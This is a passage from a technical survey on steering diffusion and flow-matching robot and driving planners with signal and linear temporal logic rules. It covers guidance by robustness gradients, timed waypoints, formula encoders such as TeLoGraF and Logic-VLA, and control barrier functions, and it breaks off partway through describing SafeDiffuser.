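The guidance follows the same reasoning as LTLDoG's, with a likelihood of $e^r$ for a trajectory whose rule score is $r$. At each denoising step, the network gives the mean of the next, less noisy action sequence. The program simulates the resulting drive, calculates its robustness and moves the mean along the robustness gradient. It caps the change to each action at $\beta_i$, the noise level of that step, so guidance can make large changes early on and only small ones at the end. For rules that involve several vehicles, such as avoiding collisions, the program denoises all the vehicles' plans together, and the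 gradient can change every plan. The program generates several guided plans this way and keeps the one that best satisfies the rule.

Zhong and colleagues ran 100 scenes for 20 seconds each, with every vehicle replanning twice a second. The violation scores in the table have different units, so they can be compared only within a row. The failure rate is the share of vehicles that collided or left the road.

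| Rule | Violation, unguided | Violation, guided | Failures, unguided | Failures, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 30.1% | 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Do not collide | 0.172 | 0.040 | 30.1% | 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 30.1% | 45.5% |
| Reach a given point | 7.052 | 1.943 | 30.1% | 38.7% |

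Guidance worked very well for the speed rules, and slower cars also crashed less. Guiding cars to stay on the road hardly improved their score, and failures rose by half. The formula for that rule covers only the edges of the road, so pushing cars away from the edge may have sent them into other vehicles. The same weakness let LTLDoG's plans run through walls.

One of the rules shows how easily a formula with time limits can go wrong. For a stop sign, Zhong and colleagues give

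$$\Box\big(\textit{StopArea} \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box_{[0,m]}(\textit{StopArea} \wedge \textit{Stopped})\big)$$

where ⇒ means "implies". The intention is that a car entering the area must stop there for $m$ time units. Read strictly, the formula never lets the car leave. At its last moment in the area, after a proper stop, the car is still in *StopArea*, so it owes another stop. A condition that applies only on entry would avoid this. The test would not have exposed the problem, because it measured only each car's lowest speed in the area. In a test that combined the stop sign with staying on the road, guidance reduced that measure from 2.57 to 0.53.

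### Building a family of rules into the data

A recording shows only what a driver did, out of all the things they could legally have done in the same situation. In *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, Meng and Fan (2025) therefore created new training data with an STL template. The template has seven adjustable parameters: a manoeuvre (keep the lane, change left or change right), a minimum and maximum speed, a safe distance from other vehicles, and three limits on the car's position and angle in its lane.

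A student spent four days labelling the manoeuvres in nuScenes. The program then set the other parameters for each recording so that the human driver's robustness was zero, which put the driver's behaviour at the boundary of what the rule allows. For each scene and manoeuvre, an optimiser searched from 64 random starting points for drives that obeyed the rule. The diffusion model trained on these drives, with the parameters as an input. A second network, RefineNet, learned to correct plans that still broke the rule.

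A user can change the parameters at test time without retraining. In one scene, the car was waiting to join a busy roundabout. With a maximum speed of 1 metre per second, it let everyone else pass first. At 4 metres per second it joined the queue but gave way to fast vehicles, and at 6 it joined and kept its place. The trained networks would have no input for a new kind of rule, such as one about stop signs, because it would not fit the template.

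The lane-change part of the template, "eventually always in the target lane", also requires less than it seems to. If the program checks "always" only up to the end of the 20-step plan, the car only has to be in that lane at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi's result about finite traces implies.

Meng and Fan use robustness guidance optionally and only in the last five denoising steps, while CTG uses it in all 100. Both systems apply the rule to the partly denoised actions, whereas LTLDoG applies it to an estimate of the clean plan. Early in the process, the partly denoised actions are mostly noise, which probably helps explain why Meng and Fan found the last few steps sufficient. In the table, compliance is the share of generated plans that satisfied the rule.

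| Method | Compliance | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 5.0% | 0.08 s |
| CTG, adapted by Meng and Fan | 26.7% | 13.58 s |
| Meng and Fan, unguided | 44.2% | 0.17 s |
| Meng and Fan, guided | 54.4% | 0.79 s |
| Trajectory optimisation | 74.6% | 36.21 s |

The diffusion model was trained on the optimiser's data but rarely obeyed the rule without guidance, so imitating compliant drives was not enough. The optimiser obeyed the rule most often but took about 46 times as long as the guided system.

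Speed matters because a car has to replan constantly. In a simulation of 26 difficult situations with half-second steps, Meng and Fan's guided system took 0.38 seconds per step and CTG took 9.28 seconds. The program generated 64 plans at each step and used the first action of the one with the highest robustness. The guided system collided in two of the 26 situations, CTG in three and the unguided system in five. Meng and Fan list the lack of guarantees among their system's limitations.

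### Finding a gradient for policies without states

CTG could generate actions alone because a few equations describe how a car moves. No such equations are at hand for a can in a robot's gripper, whose tilt depends on the grasp. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, published in June, replace the equations with a learned world model. (The automaton-based system in the previous section is their later work.)

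The world model $f$ learns from the same demonstrations as the policy, but separately, so it can serve a policy that someone else has already trained. At each denoising step, the program applies $f$ repeatedly to the noisy action chunk $a^i$. This gives the predicted states $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_H$, whose robustness guides the denoising:

$$a^{i-1} = \mu_\theta(a^i, s_0, i) + \lambda\,\nabla_{a^i}\,\rho(\varphi, \hat s_{1:H}) + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon$$

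Here $\mu_\theta$ is the policy's ordinary denoising step and λ is the guidance strength. The gradient comes from the chain rule. For the action at step $t$,

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial a_t} = \sum_{k=t+1}^{H} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \hat s_k}\; \frac{\partial \hat s_k}{\partial \hat s_{k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \hat s_{t+2}}{\partial \hat s_{t+1}}\; \frac{\partial \hat s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}$$

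Suppose the can tilts too far at step 10. The first factor gives the direction the can should turn at that step. The later factors trace the tilt back through the predicted states to an earlier wrist movement. After the last denoising step, the program takes a few more gradient steps on the finished actions.

The test used Can Transport, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a can and drops it into a box. The demonstrations came from people who did this in different ways, and many tilted the can. The rule was to keep it within 5 degrees of upright:

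$$\Box\,(R_{zz} > \cos 5^\circ)$$

where $R_{zz}$ is the cosine of the angle between the can's axis and the vertical. The table gives the results for 50 runs of each method.

| Method | Average tilt | Runs that broke the rule | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided policy | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
| Sample-and-rank | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
| Guidance | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

Guidance reduced the number of runs with violations from 42 to 2, with no task failures, though the true rate is somewhat uncertain with 50 runs. The rule is also well suited to guidance because it concerns a continuous quantity that the arm can correct by turning its wrist, and the program can check it on each chunk separately.

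Even here, the choice of formula affects the guidance, because a cosine is flat at zero degrees and its gradient fades as the can straightens. Writing the rule in degrees instead of as a cosine would avoid this but, like any change of unit, would require a different λ.

### Why ranking samples failed

Sample-and-rank uses the same world model and robustness measure, but no gradient. The program samples several chunks from the unguided policy, predicts the result of each and executes the one with the highest robustness. It can only choose among the chunks it samples, so if nearly all of them tilt the can, the best one will probably tilt it too.

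A rule of the form "always" makes this much worse, because one bad chunk spoils the whole run. Suppose that 2% of the policy's chunks keep the can upright and the program generates 32 candidates each time. The chance that at least one is good is

$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%$$

If a run has ten such chunks, the chance of finding a good one every time is $0.48^{10}$, less than one in a thousand. If half of the policy's chunks were good, the same procedure would almost never fail. (Zoellner and colleagues do not give the number of candidates in their test, so more candidates might have narrowed the gap.)

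The grasp may add to the problem. If the gripper picks up the can at an angle, all later chunks start from a tilted can, and the policy has learned from demonstrations in which people carried on from there. Before the grasp, the can stands on the table, so every candidate looks equally good. Guidance has the same limitation before the grasp, but afterwards it can adjust the wrist's movement in a direction that no sampled chunk contains.

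CTG's tests show the same pattern. For the speed limit, picking the best of several unguided plans reduced the violation score only from 1.38 to 1.33. Guidance alone reduced it to 0.04, and the two together reduced it to 0.02. Picking works much better once guidance has brought the candidates close to what the rule requires.

### What an inaccurate world model would do

Zoellner and colleagues show an example where their world model accurately predicts the can's motion over a whole chunk. They don't test guidance with a less accurate model, but the likely effects of one can be inferred from the method.

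Errors build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose the model is wrong by up to 0.1 degrees at each step and every existing error grows by 10% per step. After 16 steps the error can reach

$$0.1 \times \frac{1.1^{16} - 1}{1.1 - 1} \approx 3.6 \text{ degrees}$$

which is most of the 5 degrees that the rule allows. A can predicted at 2 degrees might really be at 5.6. Replanning limits the damage, since every new chunk starts from the can's actual state, but it cannot undo a violation that has already happened.

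Guidance also tends to find actions for which the world model's prediction is too optimistic, just as an unrestricted search would find actions that DOPPLER's critic overestimates. Sample-and-rank does this less, because its candidates stay close to the demonstrations the world model was trained on. The extra gradient steps after denoising are the riskiest, because no later denoising step brings the actions back towards the data.

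If the model predicts the reverse of a wrist movement's real effect, guidance will tilt the can further while the predicted robustness improves. Checking the finished chunk with the same model would not reveal the error, but comparing the model's predictions with the robot's sensor readings a moment later would. An engineer can also guide towards a stricter rule than the real one, such as a tilt limit of 2 degrees instead of 5, to leave some room for prediction errors.

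### Turning deadlines into waypoints

A chunk that lasts a second or two is too short for checking a rule such as "reach the charger within a minute". A planner that generates the whole trajectory can evaluate the rule, but the gradient handles deadlines poorly because it changes the robot's position at each step and can't change the timing directly. If a robot reaches region *B* at step 50 but the window closes at step 45, the guidance pulls its position at step 45 towards *B*. The diffusion model then has to adjust the rest of the trajectory so that the robot arrives sooner.

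With several deadlines, the difficulty multiplies. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Trajectory Planning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, use this formula as an example:

$$\Diamond_{[0,35]}\Big(A \wedge \Diamond_{[35,45]}\big(B \wedge \Diamond_{[10,30]}\,C\big)\Big) \wedge \Box_{[0,110]}(\neg D \wedge \neg E)$$

The robot must reach *A* within 35 steps, reach *B* between 35 and 45 steps after that, and reach *C* between 10 and 30 steps after *B*. It must also stay out of *D* and *E* for 110 steps. There are 36 × 11 × 21 = 8,316 ways to choose the three arrival times, and exact robustness depends only on the choice that is best for the current plan. Its gradient can improve the plan for those times, but it doesn't show whether very different times would be easier to meet.

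Liu and colleagues choose the timetable first and generate the motion afterwards. Their program replaces each "eventually" with a time variable, which splits the formula into places to reach and places to avoid:

| Requirement | Time | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Be in *A* | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 35 |
| Be in *B* | $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ | $\lambda_2$ from 35 to 45 |
| Be in *C* | $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3$ | $\lambda_3$ from 10 to 30 |
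| Stay out of *D* and *E* | every step from 0 to 110 | – |

A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when some allowed choice of the three variables makes every row true.

A search then fills in the values. It picks a point in *A* and estimates how many steps the trip will take, using a small network trained on the same recorded motion as the diffusion model. Suppose the estimate is 20 steps, so $\lambda_1 = 20$ and the window for *B* is steps 55 to 65. If the network estimates 25 steps from *A* to *B*, the robot could arrive at step 45, which is too early, so the search assigns step 55. That puts the window for *C* at steps 65 to 85. If the estimate from *B* to *C* is 30 steps, the robot arrives at step 85, the last step allowed. If it is 40, the robot would be late, so the search would try other points in *C* and then revise its earlier choices.

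The result is a list of places with exact times. Inpainting requires such a list, and the robot dog's passageway rule did not provide one. The diffusion model generates separate segments from the start to *A*, from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, each with fixed endpoints and the required number of steps. The robot then waits in *C* until step 110, when the ban on *D* and *E* ends.

The program applies SafeDiffuser's corrections during denoising to keep each segment out of *D* and *E*. In Liu and colleagues' example, the plan had a robustness of 0.180 and the robot's actual motion had a robustness of 0.115. Both satisfy the formula, but the margin shrank by more than a third during execution.

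The diffusion model only has to connect two points and never receives the formula, so Liu and colleagues could use the ordinary maze recordings for every task. They compared their planner with one that guides a whole trajectory by robustness, as CTG does. The table gives the ranges across three of the simpler task types, with success measured on the executed motion.

| Maze | Success, robustness guidance | Success, timed waypoints | Planning time, robustness guidance | Planning time, timed waypoints |
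|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 32–80% | 91–97% | 13–20 s | 0.6–1.3 s |
| Medium | 35–70% | 83–95% | 54–130 s | 2.7–5.5 s |
| Large | 17–35% | 79–92% | 55–136 s | 2.9–5.6 s |

Robustness guidance did even worse on harder types of task, while the new planner still succeeded at least 69% of the time in the large maze. The planner also succeeded in over 84% of tasks with a simulated robot arm and over 60% with a four-legged robot, which is harder to control.

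These rates are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues didn't know which of their random tasks were possible and kept only those for which their own search found a timetable. To measure what the search misses, they built another environment with known dynamics and used an optimisation method to certify which tasks were feasible. The search found a timetable for more than 80% of the certified tasks, so it may reject up to a fifth of feasible tasks before the diffusion model generates anything. Liu and colleagues also prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if it visits every waypoint on time and obeys every ban, but they cannot guarantee that a real robot can follow it.

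The same split works without a diffusion model. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that heads for each timed subgoal. At test time, it samples many timetables and uses the one a learned critic rates highest. It leaves out formulas of the form "always eventually", because each time step covered by "always" would need its own time variable.

### Choosing between alternatives

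Rules containing "or" are hard to fit into a timetable, so Liu and colleagues rewrite a formula as a list of alternatives without "or", and the robot needs to satisfy only one of them. This rewriting can make a rule stricter. For example, "always be in the corridor or the kitchen" becomes "always be in the corridor, or always be in the kitchen", so the robot can no longer move between the two. A plan that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original, but the planner may fail to find one even when the original rule is easy to satisfy.

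The planner must also decide which alternative to attempt. Ye, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection in Dynamic Semantic Maps*, score each one before planning and take the lowest score:

$$S = 0.2\,(10 N_\Diamond + 20 N_\Box + 30 N_{\mathsf U}) + 0.2 \sum_R d(R) - 0.1 \sum_\delta \sqrt{\delta}$$

The three counts are the numbers of "eventually", "always" and "until" operators, $d(R)$ is the distance through the maze to each region the alternative mentions, and the δ values are the lengths of its time windows and the gaps between its subtasks. One more "eventually" counts as much against an alternative as ten more units of distance.

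Suppose a robot may either reach a kitchen 14 cells away within 36 steps, or visit a charger 3 cells away and a door 4 cells away, each within 16 steps. If we ignore gaps between subtasks, the kitchen scores 2 + 2.8 − 0.6 = 4.2 and the two visits together score 4 + 1.4 − 0.8 = 4.6. The program chooses the kitchen, which has the lower score despite being farther away because it is a single task.

The score is crude. It gives a bonus for long time windows, which makes sense for "eventually" but not for "always", where a longer window is harder to satisfy. As defined, it also adds the distance to regions that the robot only has to avoid.

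Ye and colleagues' planner uses an autoregressive Transformer, which predicts a trajectory one state at a time, instead of a diffusion model. The network receives the map as input, so it can plan in mazes that were not in its training data, although the map stays fixed during each task. In the largest mazes, scoring the alternatives raised the planner's success rate from 48.0% without scoring to 54.8% with one model of robot motion, and from 42.5% to 47.8% with another. In the smallest mazes, the rate rose from 72.2% to 76.5% with the first motion model but fell from 50.4% to 49.3% with the second. Planning took a little over a second either way. About half of the tasks in the largest mazes still failed, so choosing a poor alternative was evidently not the main problem.

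### Many robots, compared with an optimiser

A standard way to plan for STL is mixed-integer linear programming. It turns the formula into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the robot is in *A* at step 12, and a solver searches for a plan that meets them all. *STL-SVPIO*, a paper on another STL planner, notes that the required time can grow exponentially. Planning for several robots takes even longer because every pair needs its own constraints against collisions. In earlier tests, solvers ran out of time on simple tasks with only five robots.

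In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (August 2026), Eappen, Xiong and colleagues guide up to 128 robots at once, again using robustness gradients instead of splitting the formula. Their diffusion model learned from 10,000 single-robot trajectories produced by an optimiser, so some of the solver's work moves from test time to training.

At test time, the program denoises the plans for all the robots together. One part of the guidance raises the robustness of each robot's formula. In roughly the last fifth of the denoising steps, another part simulates the robots' collision-avoiding controller and penalises plans that the robots could not follow. The program draws eight candidate plans at a time and tests them with exact robustness. It draws again for any robot whose plan fails, up to 40 times.

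Eappen and colleagues compared their planner with a mixed-integer solver, which they ran separately for each robot, leaving collision avoidance to the same controller. Success meant that every robot satisfied its formula and none collided. Their planner had a 20% higher success rate on average and was 3 to 200 times as fast, typically taking about a second while the solver took more than ten. With 32 robots, their planner succeeded at least 84% of the time for every type of task, while the solver averaged 64%.

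Much of this advantage comes from planning for the robots together. When Eappen and colleagues guided the diffusion model for each robot separately, the average with 32 robots fell below 79%. Collisions occurred in 27.5% of those runs and 34.4% of the solver's, compared with 10.9% of the joint planner's. However, the joint planner's paths were about 48% longer than the solver's.

When a team had to divide tasks among its members, a solver that planned for all the robots at once did nearly as well as possible with eight robots. With more, it ran for over ten minutes without finishing. The joint diffusion planner still averaged a success rate near 90% with 32 robots.

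The planner needs an accurate model of how the robots move, and most of the tests had no obstacles. The planner also does worse in crowded spaces. With 128 robots on a larger map, only 42% stayed safe, compared with 95% with 32 robots, and the planner's success rate was no better than the solver's. Eappen and colleagues attribute this to the controller, which could not keep so many robots apart.

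## Policies trained to take the formula as input

Guidance has to evaluate the rule repeatedly while the plan takes shape, which took the adapted version of CTG over nine seconds per driving decision. A network can instead receive the formula as an input, much as a vision-language-action model receives a verbal instruction. It then learns the distribution

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid s_0, \varphi)$$

of trajectories given a starting state $s_0$ and a formula φ. The user can still supply a new rule after training without changing the weights. But no gradient of the rule steers the generation, so the robot's obedience depends on what the network learned from the formulas in its training data. (LTLDoG-R's second network also takes the formula as input, but it only guides a motion model that never receives it.)

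### Encoding a formula as a graph

Meng and Fan (2025), in *TeLoGraF*, trained a model of this kind for STL. Their program first turns the formula into a tree. For example, "reach the kitchen within 40 steps and never enter the passageway" is

$$\Diamond_{[0,40]}\,\textit{Kitchen} \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,64]}\,\neg\textit{Passageway}$$

and its tree has six nodes: "and", "eventually", "always", "not" and the two regions. Each node carries eight numbers, which give its type, the start and end of its time window, the region's three coordinates and size, and whether the node is the left side of an "until". An edge runs from each part of the formula to the operator that contains it.

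A graph convolutional network with four hidden layers processes the tree. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its parts, so information moves up one level. The program then pools all the nodes into a list of 256 numbers, $z_\varphi$. Swapping the two sides of an "and" changes neither the formula's meaning nor this list.

The generator uses flow matching, with $z_\varphi$ and the starting state as additional inputs. The encoder and generator train together on the standard flow-matching loss, which contains no robustness term, so the model learns to follow a formula only by imitating trajectories that satisfy it.

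This requires many formulas paired with demonstrations. Meng and Fan generated 40,000 formulas for each of five simulated robots, with two demonstrations per formula, and trained on 80% of the data. The formulas follow four templates: reach one goal, reach some combination of goals, visit goals in a fixed order, or visit some goals only after others. The last template uses "until", so it covers the robot dog's passageway rule. For three of the robots, an optimiser searched for trajectories with high robustness. For the two maze robots, a program planned a route, then added time windows that the route already met.

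### What 1,024 samples conceal

On a simulated Panda robot arm, a version of TeLoGraF with 10 flow steps instead of 100 was about 124 times as fast as a gradient-based planner and 61 times as fast as a sampling-based one, and it satisfied more formulas than either. It also outperformed Meng and Fan's adaptations of CTG and LTLDoG on most robots, though the results in the mazes were very close.

TeLoGraF, a policy trained to take the formula as input, satisfied 97% of its training formulas for a simulated car but only 45% of new formulas from the same templates. It satisfied nearly all the new single-goal formulas, so the failures came mainly from the other three templates.

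Even the 45% depends on generating 1,024 trajectories for each formula and keeping the one with the highest robustness. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-TL-Action*, measured how much this selection contributes. They tested a similar model, also with exact object coordinates, on 128 new formulas for the Panda arm:

| Trajectories per formula | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
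| Formulas with at least one success | 4.7% | 30.2% | 41.9% | 52.3% | 59.1% |

If every trajectory had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, 64 attempts per formula would produce at least one success for about 95% of formulas. The actual figure is 41.9%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain formulas. About two in five formulas had no success even after 1,024 attempts. Generating more trajectories therefore helps little when the model has not learned to follow a rule.

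Keeping the best trajectory also requires a way to score each one. TeLoGraF's formulas contain the coordinates of every region, so a program can calculate robustness directly. *Vision-TL-Action* replaces the coordinates with camera images, but its evaluation still scores the candidates with the simulator's exact geometry. A robot with only the images would need another way to choose a trajectory.

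### Adding a rule to a verbal instruction

Logic-VLA keeps the verbal instruction and adds an STL formula. A warehouse drone might be told to visit three areas in order, while the formula requires it to stay below a certain height. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on their navigation tasks, then trained it in two further stages to follow formulas.

The formula encoder is based on TeLoGraF's but leaves out the positions of objects. The basic statements in its formulas compare one of the drone's coordinates with a threshold, such as $z \le 3$. Before connecting the encoder to π0.5, Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of flights and formulas to help predict the robustness of each pair. This teaches the encoder how thresholds and time windows affect whether a flight satisfies a formula. The policy then takes the encoded formula as input, along with the images and the instruction.

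The training data came from 3,000 recorded flights in ten simulated warehouses. A program checked the flights against a large set of formulas, so one flight could serve as an example for several of them. In the first stage, the policy learned to imitate flights that satisfied the formula it received.

Imitation alone does not show the policy what to avoid. The second stage therefore used 13,494 pairs of flights with the same task, the same formula and similar starting conditions, where one flight satisfied the formula and the other violated it. Let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be the policy's flow-matching losses on the satisfying and the violating flight, averaged over several parts of the flight, and let $\ell^+_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell^-_{\text{ref}}$ be the losses of a frozen copy from the first stage. A lower loss means that the policy is more likely to fly that way. Training pushes the margin

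$$\Delta = \beta\big[(\ell^+_{\text{ref}} - \ell^+) - (\ell^-_{\text{ref}} - \ell^-)\big]$$

towards a fixed target, where β sets the scale.

The margin can grow even while the policy fits the satisfying flight less well. If both reference losses are 1.0 and training raises $\ell^+$ to 1.2 and $\ell^-$ to 1.6, the margin rises from 0 to 0.4β. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever $\ell^+$ exceeds $\ell^+_{\text{ref}}$.

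### The drone tests

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on formulas from training, on familiar structures with new thresholds and time windows, and on three held-out structures. Each cell gives the share of flights that satisfied the formula, followed by the share that completed the verbal task.

| Policy | Training formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
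| Imitation only | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
| Imitation plus robustness | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| Same, double robustness weight | 78.8% / 45.0% | 72.1% / 47.4% | 81.8% / 42.0% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

Logic-VLA satisfied the rule 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the policy that received no formula, and its task success rate was at most 1.8 points lower. Between 18% and 25% of its flights still broke the rule. The satisfaction and success rates don't show exactly how many flights both obeyed the rule and completed the task, but on the training formulas the share must lie between 71% and 82%.

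Maximising robustness directly hurt task performance because it kept rewarding a larger margin after the drone had satisfied the rule. When robustness was given double weight, its average on training formulas was 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, but fewer flights satisfied the formula. LTLDoG's guidance has the same tendency.

The graph encoder helped, but less when the formulas had new numbers. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that received the formula in the verbal instruction instead, keeping the rest of the training the same. Its satisfaction rate was 66.5% on training formulas and 70.1% on formulas with new numbers. Logic-VLA's rates were 15.5 and 4.7 points higher, respectively.

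Wang and colleagues assume that the formula never conflicts with the verbal task, so the tests leave out such conflicts, which matter for safety norms. If someone tells the drone to fetch a box from an area that the formula forbids, the training doesn't determine whether the drone should follow the instruction or the formula.

### Building one rule into the weights

A more direct way to train for a rule is to put it in the loss. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues did this for transformers that learn from recorded behaviour, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, published in July 2026. Their loss is

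$$L = \alpha L_\varphi + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{data}}, \qquad L_\varphi = -\log \hat P(\tau \models \varphi)$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ rewards imitation of the recordings, $\hat P$ is the estimated probability that the model's trajectories satisfy the LTLf formula, and α sets the balance.

To estimate that probability, the program compiles the formula into an automaton and tracks how likely the automaton is to be in each state. Take the dog's rule, and suppose that at every step the model gives a 10% probability to the kitchen, 5% to the passageway and 85% to neither. The probabilities then develop as follows:

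| After step | Waiting | Fulfilled | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 18.5% | 9.3% |

Raising the probability of the kitchen raises the probability of *fulfilled*, so there is a gradient even though the labels are only true or false. In practice, the program samples trajectories from the model in a softened form that stays differentiable, and runs the automaton on them.

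The test environment was a grid with bombs, walls and goals. One of the two models, a Decision Transformer, generates only actions, so it needed a learned model of the environment to supply the states. Without the logic loss, it always hit a bomb. With the best α for each rule, it always satisfied both "never enter a bomb cell" and a harder rule that also required it to reach a goal. The other model, a Trajectory Transformer, increased its satisfaction rate only from 35.3% to 49.9% on the first rule and from 1.8% to 4.7% on the second.

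The perfect scores come from very few trained models. For the first rule, the Decision Transformer reached a goal in 50% of runs because only one of the trained models did so. The best value of α also changed between versions of the paper. In the June version by Ansarifard and colleagues, values up to 0.4 brought no improvement for that rule, but in the July version, 0.4 was the best value.

A policy that uses the formula only in its training loss must be retrained for each new rule. Meng and Yin's LTLDiff gives its policy the formula as an input, but each task has only one formula, so the policy cannot learn from the data how its behaviour should change when the formula does. With 100 demonstrations per task, success rose from 60% to 92% for lifting a barrier with two arms but fell from 38% to 18% for stacking a cube.

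### How many formulas are enough?

The number of ordered instructions, $M^K$ for $M$ propositions and $K$ events, soon outgrows any dataset. For the six regions of LTLDoG's mazes and five visits, it is still manageable:

$$6^5 = 7{,}776$$

A sequence of five visits, each to any of six regions, gives 7,776 possible instructions. A dataset could include them all, since TeLoGraF has about 8,000 training formulas per template for each robot. Adding a region raises the number to 16,807, and adding a visit instead raises it to 46,656. If each of the five visits can also have any of ten deadlines, there are 777.6 million instructions, and 8,000 formulas cover about one in 97,000.

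A network doesn't need to train on every formula if it learns how the parts combine. *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (2020) describes a network with one part for each operator and proposition. It generalised to unfamiliar formulas after training on about a millionth of the possible formulas of a given length. In a more complex game-like setting, however, accuracy on unfamiliar formulas was 59% after training on 1,000 formulas and only 70% after training on 4,000.

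Progress on robot arms has also been uneven. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the verbal instruction given to a vision-language-action model with a formula. On 128 new formulas for the Panda arm, their model succeeded in 18.8% of cases with one trajectory and 59.6% with the best of 256, compared with 3.9% and 53.9% for TeLoGraF. With 256 trajectories, their model satisfied every single-goal formula and 87% of those with a fixed order, but only 53% of those with "until" constraints and 39% of those that combined several goals.

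The training formulas also limit the kinds of rules a user can give. Logic-VLA's encoder has no node for "until", so the passageway rule would have to be rewritten as a long list of alternatives, one for each moment at which the robot might reach the kitchen, and its training included no formulas like that. TeLoGraF accepts a region at new coordinates, but its propositions concern only reaching and avoiding objects. According to *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), propositions that depend on a new kind of observation, such as speed or heading, are an open challenge for policies that learn to follow formulas.

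Rewriting a formula can also lower satisfaction, even when its meaning is familiar and stays the same. "A and B" means the same as "A and B and B", but the second has a larger tree. When Meng and Fan added such duplicates to their test formulas, satisfaction fell with every encoder they tried, though less with the graph-based ones. Duplicates would not affect guidance with exact robustness, because they leave the minimum unchanged.

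Execution poses another difficulty, because Logic-VLA receives the same formula each time it generates new actions, along with the latest camera images. If the robot looks at the passageway before and after visiting the kitchen, the images may be identical, and the formula doesn't record the visit. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the planner in *GraF-VTA* a short memory of earlier images, which raised its best-of-256 success on the Panda arm from 53.9% to 62.5%. Progression is a more direct solution because it replaces the formula with what remains to be done, and in *LTL2Action* it improved both learning and generalisation.

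None of these models gives a warning when a formula is too unfamiliar. The network generates a trajectory for any formula the encoder can process, and Meng and Fan state that TeLoGraF does not guarantee a correct result. A separate check would catch some errors. For example, Logic-VLA's actions are target positions for the drone, so a program could test each chunk of actions against a height limit before the drone flies it, although the drone might still drift from those positions.

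## Hard constraints inside the sampler

Guidance and trained-in formulas make violations less likely but don't rule them out. A rule such as "never enter the server room" can be enforced more strictly because it applies to each planned position separately. As the sampler generates a plan, it can find every position inside the room and move it out. Several samplers do this, and most come with a proof that the finished plan obeys the rule. But the proofs cover only the plan, not the robot's actual movement, and in tests robots following such plans often still broke the rule.

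### Control barrier functions

Many of these samplers borrow a tool from control theory. A control barrier function $b(s)$ is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the controller must keep it from falling too fast:

$$\dot b(s) \ge -\alpha(b(s))$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. At the boundary, $b$ cannot fall, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

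Suppose the robot dog must not cross a line on the floor. Let $b$ be its distance from the line in metres, and let $\alpha(b) = 0.5\,b$ be its maximum approach speed in metres per second. The dog may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, 0.5 from 1 metre and 0.05 from 10 centimetres. If it starts 2 metres away and always approaches at the maximum speed, it is still about 1.3 centimetres short of the line after ten seconds.

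A safety filter uses this condition to correct the controller's commands. It picks the velocity $u$ closest to the requested velocity $u_{\text{ref}}$ that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(s) \cdot u + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. If the dog is 1 metre from the line and the controller's command is 0.8 metres per second towards it and 0.6 along it, the filter reduces the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.6 unchanged. Engineers usually apply such filters to a robot's commands, including those from vision-language-action models.

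### SafeDiffuser: a barrier in denoising time

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the condition to the denoising process instead. As the sampler removes noise, each position in the plan moves across the map, and SafeDiffuser treats it as a small robot with its own safety filter. Each denoising step has three parts:

1. Diffuser takes an ordinary denoising step. The change in each position $s_t$, divided by the length of the step, is its preferred velocity $v_t$.
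2. A quadratic program finds the closest velocities $u_t$ that satisfy the barrier condition at every robot time step:

$$\min_{u} \sum_t \|u_t - v_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(s_t) \cdot u_t + \kappa\,\big(b(s_t) - \delta\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

3. The program moves the positions at the corrected velocities.

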